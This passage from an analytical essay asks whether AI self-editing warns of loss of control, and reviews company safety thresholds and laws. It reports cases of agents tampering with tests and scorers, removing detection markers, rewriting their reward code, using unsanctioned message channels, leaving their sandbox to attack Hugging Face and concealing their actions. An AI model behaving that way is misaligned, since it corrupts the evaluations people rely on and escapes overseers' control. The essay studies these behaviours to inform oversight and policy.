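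These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Companies can count how often apparently harmless agents show a sign. To measure how often dangerous agents show it, researchers need agents they know to be dangerous, and they mostly have to build these on purpose, as Roesner and Kohno did with their poisoned tests. The count for harmless agents is useful even on its own, because the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the share of dangerous agents that show the sign, can't exceed 1. If 90% of harmless agents edit themselves, seeing an agent do so can't raise the odds of danger by more than about 11%, even if every dangerous agent does so too.

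### When a weak sign is enough

This arithmetic doesn't refute the case for an early alarm, since a modest precaution can be worthwhile even after a weak sign if the possible loss is large. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that where harm may be irreversible, people should respond to weak evidence by looking for better evidence, without dismissing the risk or sounding a short-term alarm.

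That argument is right about precautions, but self-edits play little part in it. Suppose a dangerous agent would cost its owner a million euros, and a precaution would prevent the whole loss. The precaution is worth up to 5,000 euros for an agent the owner knows nothing about, about 5,500 after an ordinary self-edit, and about 231,000 after an unapproved, unlogged one. A precaution that costs 1,000 euros is therefore already worth taking before the owner sees any self-edit. If the company in the example took the precaution only with agents that edit themselves, it would skip just 95 agents out of 1,000.

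A self-edit warrants some precautions, such as saving a copy of the agent beforehand and rerunning the tests afterwards. These precautions address self-editing as a risk factor rather than a warning sign, and they would be just as sensible if an engineer had made the edit.

### Edits that nobody requested

An edit that nobody asked for should be more informative, since obedience can't explain it. The best-known case involves the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that ran experiments and wrote research papers about them. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, some experiments ran past the researchers' time limit. In some of those cases, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the copies multiplied until a person stepped in.

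A system that makes whatever change gets past the current error, without considering the consequences, could well do this, though people have often retold it as a machine resisting its constraints, which is how it sounds. The same explanation fits a third case, in another run, where the system saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. That gained it nothing, and a system trying to escape its limits would have had little reason to do it. The researchers had also isolated the system only minimally, so little stood in the way of a careless change. They didn't report how often these behaviors occurred. The relaunching code was in an experiment file, so it's doubtful that the system modified itself at all in the run where it relaunched.

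The Darwin Gödel Machine provides somewhat stronger evidence, because the versions that removed the markers Sakana AI used to detect fake tool use had instructions not to, so ignorance of the rule can't explain what they did. Poor instruction-following could still explain it, and so could the search, which makes many modified agents and favours high scorers. If one version in fifty happens to break the test and gets a perfect score, the search will tend to build on that version, even if no agent planned this.

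Selection alone can produce behaviour that looks like deceit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, also describes an older experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) with small self-copying computer programs. The researchers wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so they tested every mutant in isolation and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. These programs had no understanding of anything, but many people would call the same behaviour scheming in a language model.

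Literal optimisation, in which a system pursues a measure as written rather than as its designers meant it, is therefore a serious alternative explanation to intent. *AI Finds A Way* contains several recent examples. In one, a program that generated coding puzzles had to fill an archive with many different kinds of puzzle, and it did so partly by attaching false descriptions to simple ones. A second model, which was supposed to sort the puzzles, relied on those descriptions. Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. But they mostly left out tests staged to elicit bad behaviour, so the developers in these accounts usually had other aims.

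The two explanations call for different responses. If an agent broke a test because doing so raised its score, moving the test out of reach should largely solve the problem. An agent with a further aim would look for another way to achieve it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends reporting whether such behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole, which would help distinguish the two cases. Neither *The AI Scientist* nor Sakana AI's account of the Darwin Gödel Machine reports such a check.

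### How often self-editing agents tamper

These early stories included no rates, but Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) have since reported some in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They use "harness tampering" to mean edits to an agent's scaffold that make results look better than they are, or that break a rule about how the system should run, measure, record or select its versions. Examples include edits that overwrite a recorded score or lose track of which version earned a score.

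To find an auditor they could trust, the researchers took real edits from three self-improving systems and had a language model plant pairs of changes in them, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. They then asked several models to find the harmful changes. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model that found 74.9% of the harmful changes and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, and used it to audit the published records of five systems.

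| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

(ScientistOne automates research and changes its working files, not its own scaffold.)

The findings also lasted. The best agents at the end of the Hyperagents runs had an average of 5.2 of them, and those from the Darwin Gödel Machine had 3.5. Some dated from the first ten rounds and had remained through dozens of later edits. An archive of every change allowed the researchers to catch the missing markers, but such an archive evidently isn't enough if nobody reads it closely.

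Sakana AI's own review of the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments had found edits "focused solely on improving coding capabilities". It is hard to square that with tampering in 63.1% of rounds, but part of the gap may come from the auditor. A false alarm rate of 6.3% applies to single edits, and one round can contain many. With ten independent harmless edits in a round, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

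$$1 - 0.937^{10} \approx 0.48$$

Ordinary edits probably set off fewer false alarms than the harmless edits in the test, because those were designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted cases, so it can undercount tampering as well as overcount it.

The definition probably explains more of the gap. Wang and colleagues label an edit by what it did to the system, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit helped it. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the findings concerned the recording of results, and some of those may simply be record-keeping errors. About half of the findings for Hyperagents were breaches of procedure.

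These figures limit how much such edits can reveal. If we assume that none of the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs was heading towards loss of control, then harmless rounds show tampering 63.1% of the time, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.631, or about 1.6. For ADAS it can't exceed 1.2. Tampering in this broad sense is therefore a poor warning sign, but it is a serious risk factor, because people who rely on corrupted scores will keep the wrong agents and trust them too much.

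### Rarer and more telling behaviour

Narrower kinds of tampering occur much less often, at least in published tests. Denison and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Uuk and colleagues assess in their review, trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat. When they then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward, the models rewrote it less than 1% of the time. Nobody had trained them to do that, and neither retraining them to stop cheating nor training them to be harmless removed the behaviour completely.

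Rewriting its own reward can be a strong sign about a model even when it happens rarely. If ordinary models never do this, a single case is strong evidence that something in the model's training went wrong. It's less clear how often it would happen without such training. Uuk and colleagues note that the series of environments was artificial and might not arise naturally.

More recent figures, though they don't measure self-editing, suggest that ordinary training can have a similar effect on cheating in general. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of tool use in which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the tasks 0.6% of the time. A related model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), R1-Zero, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey warns against combining such rates across studies, because they depend on the tasks, on the scaffold and on whether the model could see the scoring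 code. It also cites reports by the evaluator METR of frontier models manipulating the timer in a test, much as the AI Scientist tried to change its time limit.

A model that cheats may have learned a single trick or a general habit, and which one it learned affects what to expect of it next. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this with two models that researchers had trained to cheat. The experimenters used made-up documents to lead each model to believe that the grader preferred one programming style or its opposite. Across four coding tests, the cheating models generally shifted further towards the style they believed the grader preferred than the models they were trained from did. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so the training seems to have given the models a broader tendency to please whoever grades them.

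A tendency to game tests lies somewhere between a hidden plan and a blind search. A model with this tendency needs no goal beyond a high score, but moving one test out of its reach won't fix the problem, because the model will treat the next test the same way. If an invoice agent has once edited the sample invoices that staff use to check it, staff should expect it to game other measures too, such as the number of payments made on time.

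### What came before the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers considered the incident the first real case of loss of control. We can therefore use it to check which warning signs came first.

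Self-editing doesn't seem to have been among the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. Press accounts of the breach and the investigations that followed don't mention models rewriting their own code or weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed about two months earlier that agents were exchanging messages through a channel nobody had given them for that purpose, and that some were going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same channel, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

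The message channel was probably the closest thing to self-editing. Agents used it to pass on tips that changed what other agents did, so it worked a little like a shared memory. By a generous definition, that is a lasting change to the system. But an alarm for self-edits would have monitored the agents' files, and the useful sign was that the agents had found a channel outside those files.

The agents also altered records of what they had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, of 1,200 agents that used the channel. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the test as intended, and they spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept those answers. They attacked Hugging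 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This behaviour doesn't seem to fit neatly into either intent or literal optimisation. The agents planned over several days, divided up the work and hid what they had done, which is far more deliberate than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. But as far as the investigators could tell from the agents' written reasoning, the plan was still meant to raise the score. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, so the training may have strengthened this habit.

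The incident matches several of the level 4 descriptions on IST's scale, including strategic concealment and measurable harm. Yet the people who saw the June alarm let the test continue, perhaps partly because it was a test of hacking ability, where suspicious activity is normal. The alarm therefore carried less information than it would have in an accounts department.

The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated case. Booth quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Based on the published evidence, a company watching only for self-edits would have had no warning of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had better warning signs than self-edits but didn't act on them in time.

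### The October 2026 review

Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic assessment of this kind of evidence in October 2026. They chose 19 studies and rated how well each supports the claim that AI systems have one of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them independently judged whether a study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

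They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that most of the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses. The rating isn't an estimate of probability, so it can't be used in Bayes' rule. Six of the eight properties received this rating, including reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. On balance, the evidence went against situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances.

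When Uuk and colleagues varied their rating standards, they found that stricter raters would have called nearly everything except strategic deception speculative. They chose studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favours striking results. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but a verdict of "weakly plausible" would be surprising from a review biased towards alarm.

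Self-modification isn't one of the review's eight properties, so the review doesn't assess whether self-editing is a sign of danger. The closest evidence it includes is Denison and colleagues' experiment, which it classifies as evidence of reward hacking. Citing the review as proof that self-editing is harmless or dangerous would overstate its findings.

The review is also partly out of date, because it covers systems available up to the middle of 2025 and does not assess the later attack on Hugging Face. Its most common criticism is that no study scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous abilities. The attack did happen in the real world, but the models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public products.

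## Thresholds in company policies, laws and proposals

The OpenAI staff who saw the alarm in June had to decide on the spot whether to let the test continue. With a threshold, people decide in advance what they will do once a system reaches a certain point. The obvious kind for self-editing is a threshold of autonomy, a stated degree of independence beyond which people apply stronger safeguards or stop. Companies and governments have written many thresholds for AI since 2023, but hardly any concern what a system may edit. The closest ones mostly concern how much AI research a model can do or how fast AI is improving.

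### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "high" and a "critical" threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as if each of them had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

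OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that has reached a high threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the critical threshold, it must also reduce the risks of models still in development, and for self-improvement the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. This is the strictest consequence in any of the three company policies. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be adequate, or how a "superhuman" research scientist differs from today's models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks.

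According to the same critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in OpenAI's report on its model GPT-5.5. Two outside bodies tested the model's biological abilities and three tested its hacking. The lack of outside evaluators matters more for self-improvement than it would for the other categories, because much of the relevant evidence is about how fast OpenAI's own staff work, and outsiders can't collect that themselves.

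The lagging indicator would also be met very late. If "several months" means three, at five times the 2024 pace OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress before the indicator was met. The leading indicator is meant to give earlier warning, so its vagueness is a serious flaw.

OpenAI sometimes acts before it has proof. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only high. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much easier standard to meet than having shown that it exists. If OpenAI applied the easier standard to self-improvement, the critical threshold would take effect earlier than its wording suggests.

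An agent that disabled its own tests would probably not fall under OpenAI's self-improvement category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI put evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown into separate "research" categories. OpenAI studies these risks but has not set high or critical thresholds for them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and another for sabotage.

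A model can cross the research threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is through "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is higher.

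Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If progress normally multiplies some measure of AI by $G$ in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by $G^2$. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, which gives $G = 9$, so the threshold is a factor of 81. Doubling the researchers' output would usually fall well short of this, because progress doesn't increase in proportion to the work done.

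METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI help with code, closely resembles the second route. Benchmark scores are only a rough measure of overall capability, and the estimate doesn't show whether the trend will steepen. Still, Anthropic's policy requires only that automation be a *plausible* cause, so this route looks fairly close to being met. Full replacement looks further off, since in September AI was leading only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

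Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious security research, complete logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and public risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also recommends that every developer at this point make a strong argument that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals and are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone, because a company that paused would leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

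Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would delay development until it could make that argument or until it lost its lead. It also aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Neither commitment applies in a close race against less careful rivals, which is when commercial pressure is strongest.

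The sabotage threshold is more relevant to self-modification. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where they could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It recommends dividing up access, reviewing code and monitoring the systems' behaviour.

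Anthropic's threshold depends partly on what people let the system access, so it comes close to judging a system by the conditions it runs under. Anthropic also warns that once AI does much of the analysis behind a safety assessment, the assessors should consider whether AI has tampered with their evidence. The threshold's weak point is its standard of harm, which covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. This excludes nearly everything self-editing agents have done in published experiments.

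### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

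Google measures models' ability to do AI research with "early warning" tests, which aim to raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold. It also looks at how much AI is speeding up Google's own research. For other dangers, such as cyberattacks, an outsider might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers did. Google doesn't expect this for AI research, because it is already trying as hard as anyone to get results from its models in that area.

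At either level, Google recommends much stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It can decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not before it develops the model further.

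The three companies' measures of speed aren't interchangeable. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would cross its threshold, but OpenAI would not meet its lagging indicator. Google would presumably cross its acceleration level, but nobody outside the company can say how much acceleration "substantially" means. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes several of the changes but criticizes the framework's continued reliance on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

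A third, lower level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model internally, and adds safeguards if necessary. This is the closest Google comes to a threshold for tampering with oversight, but it depends on the model's capabilities, so giving a much weaker model write access to its own tests would not bring it any closer to this level.

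### The European code and California's law

Company policies bind only the companies themselves, which can rewrite them. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, treats loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible sources of that risk. It also asks developers to consider whether a model can modify the environment it runs in, which is closer to self-editing than anything in the company thresholds. But the code sets no threshold for any of these. Developers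 define their own risk tiers and decide what counts as reaching each one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has tiers for the same four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control.

Incident reporting under EU law has a different weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the duty to report depends on what kind of harm occurred. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, nothing public suggests a grave enough breach of fundamental rights, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission has tried to address this gap with guidelines. A self-edit that harmed nobody would be even less likely to meet the definition of a reportable incident.

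California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, is binding too. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that one of them circumvents oversight. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

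A company can therefore break the law by ignoring its own published framework, but most of the thresholds above are still not legally binding, because the company decides which promises go into the document that a court could enforce. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise says that its governance framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

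### A Senate bill and a White House accord

If passed by Congress, US Senate bill S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying it. The bill has the most direct language about self-modification. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes systems that alter their safety constraints without authorization, subvert shutdown or oversight, or merely deviate from their operators' rules.

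The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't mention self-modification. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord asks for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

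A company that took the first layer seriously might well watch for dangerous self-edits, and the auditor might ask about them. The accord also has a clause about preventing models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which an agent could breach by giving itself new permissions. But the accord doesn't require anyone to look for self-edits. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms less kindly: companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

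Two American proposals would give the government information about how far companies have automated AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have developers file disclosures about this automation every quarter and whenever something material changes. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of that automation. Neither proposal sets a point at which companies must stop, but regular figures would make it easier to choose one and harder for companies to argue later that they had never come near it.

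### The coding agent under each rule

The coding agent from the earlier example started by saving notes and ended by helping to train its successor. Suppose its owner is a large AI developer that all these rules cover. The table shows, for each rule, whether anything the agent did would trigger it.

| Rule | Step that triggers it | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement | None by itself | How much the model helps researchers, or how fast models improve |
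| Anthropic, automated research | None by itself | Whether AI could replace the research staff, or has doubled the pace |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Changing its tests or helping to train its successor | Heavy reliance on the agent, some capacity for deceit, potential for catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | None by itself | Whether AI has sped up progress or could replace a team |
| Google DeepMind, stealth | None | The model's ability to get around oversight |
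| EU code | None by itself | Tiers that the developer sets |
| SB 53, incident reports | None by itself | Injury, or deception that increases catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938 | Changing its tests | Whether the agent had authorization |
| White House accord | None | Nothing in it concerns self-editing |

Under the rules that currently apply to companies, an AI system does not cross any threshold by saving notes, rewriting tools on request, or editing its scaffold, even without approval. Read literally, the Beijing red line would forbid even saving notes. There is therefore no agreed threshold for almost all ordinary self-editing.

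These rules also do not cover the loss of human approval for scaffold edits, which left staff able only to repair bad edits afterwards. A company could make that change under these rules without telling anyone.

Under S. 2938, it counts as a loss-of-control scenario if an agent changes its tests after engineers have forbidden it to. If the engineers have given it standing permission, the same edit is authorized, and at least the part of the definition about authorization doesn't apply. A company could therefore avoid the label by granting its agents more access. Any rule that depends on authorization also needs a list of permissions that nobody may grant.

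### Speed or write access

The company thresholds for AI research are based on the speed of progress and the ability of systems, and none depends on whether a system has write access to itself. This makes sense for the danger Good and Yudkowsky described, because dangerous acceleration will eventually show up in measurements of progress, however it happens. The thresholds would still cover a team of agents that writes a successor's training code without ever editing its own files.

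Measuring the speed of AI research has drawbacks besides the delay. It doesn't show what caused an acceleration. Progress might double because a company bought twice as many chips, and none of the three policies requires a comparison that would separate that effect from other causes. More seriously, people can lose control without any acceleration. An agent that works on a small payroll program and rewrites its own tests every night may do real harm, but it will never measurably change the pace of AI research.

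A threshold based on write access would flag the payroll agent on the first day, and it is easy to check because permissions are recorded. But it would miss the team building a successor unless it also covered successors, and it would apply to thousands of harmless agents that keep notes. Engineers could also move edits outside the rule's scope, for instance by having one agent edit another.

Each approach fails where the other works, so a company could sensibly use both, measuring the pace of its research as a whole and restricting what individual agents may write to. Write restrictions don't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, and they require little more than the access controls that companies already use for their employees.

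### Where routine development ends

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has been looking for a line between routine AI development and recursive self-improvement. In its February analysis of warning signs, IST drew it where systems change their own architecture or training without human involvement. Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, connects the line to risk thresholds and safety guarantees.

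"Without human involvement" is a workable threshold in extreme cases. Development is routine when an engineer reads and approves each change to a scaffold, and it crosses the threshold when an agent alters its successor's training code and nobody checks the change. Most real work falls between these cases. An engineer who sets a goal on Monday and glances at the results on Friday is involved in some sense, and so is a manager who signs a form. Anthropic's automated reviewer is also hard to classify, because another copy of Claude, rather than a person, reads the code carefully.

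The line also ignores whether the changes make the system better at improving itself, which is what makes improvement recursive. An agent that retrained itself every night without supervision would cross the line even if it got steadily worse. This would be a flaw in a theory of intelligence explosions, but it is useful for deciding when to add safeguards. An unsupervised agent that damages itself also needs attention, and people can check who approved an edit long before they can tell whether improvements are compounding.

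### Edits to oversight machinery

Other thresholds could be based directly on self-edits. The most promising would take effect when a system edits the mechanisms people use to oversee it, because people need those mechanisms to catch every other bad edit.

Self-modification suits a firm threshold because whether an agent has changed a protected file is a yes-or-no question. An agent should have no way to change properly locked files, so a single edit means that either the lock or the agent has failed, and either failure justifies stopping the agent.

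One argument against a threshold that covers edits to tests is that programmers change tests all the time, because old ones stop matching the software. A coding agent that could never edit a test would be nearly useless. A broad definition would also raise far too many alarms, as happened when the audit by Wang and colleagues flagged most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. A threshold would have to cover edits to the tests used to evaluate the agent, but not edits to the tests in its customers' software. If a scaffold keeps its stopping rules in the same file as everything else, engineers would first have to separate them.

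A narrow rule will also miss some cases. The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds never tampered with a test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a scorer worked, not to rewrite it. Locking a file doesn't stop an agent from gaming what the file measures. The rule is still worth having because it would catch the cases in which people lose the means of detecting the ones it misses.

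### Edits without human approval

A threshold at the first unapproved edit takes effect before any harm occurs. A person can reject a bad edit while it is still a proposal, so nobody has to work out later what it affected. The rule is simple to state, and it would have applied when the coding agent's owner stopped requiring an engineer's signature.

Taken literally, though, it would overwhelm people. A company with a hundred agents that each save five notes a day would have 500 unapproved edits daily. Exempting memory would leave out one of the best-documented dangers, since saved strategies alone made the coding agent in the misevolution experiments refuse far fewer requests for malicious software. It would be better to check notes automatically, using the kind of check Mao and colleagues tested on saved skills, and require human approval for changes to the scaffold and anything more powerful.

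Reviewers can also come to approve edits as a formality, and a company would then never officially cross a threshold that depends on approval. A better threshold would be based on the share of deliberately planted faulty edits that reviewers catch.

### Edits that carry over to successors

The remaining candidate is the point where an edit passes into another model, after which restoring the agent's own files no longer undoes the edit. A threshold there would also cover AI systems that build better systems without editing themselves, which the other two candidates could miss.

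It would take little time to apply, because companies train few major models and would need a thorough review only before each one. Ginns and colleagues already want a written case and a human signature at that point, and Anthropic's sabotage threshold shows that at least one company regards it as dangerous.

It is difficult to decide which of a model's changes count as carrying over to its successor. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, and presumably much of it affects the next model in some way. If every such change counted, the threshold would have been crossed long ago and would no longer distinguish one case from another. A narrower version could cover only the training code, the training data and the tests that decide whether a successor is fit for release. Even then, an agent can influence a successor by accident if somebody later uses records of its work as training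 data.

This threshold also comes too late to help anyone who isn't building a successor model. The invoice agent could exempt its own changes from review and pay false invoices for a year without ever influencing another model. AI companies' research thresholds wouldn't help its owner, who would need a rule about changes to oversight systems.
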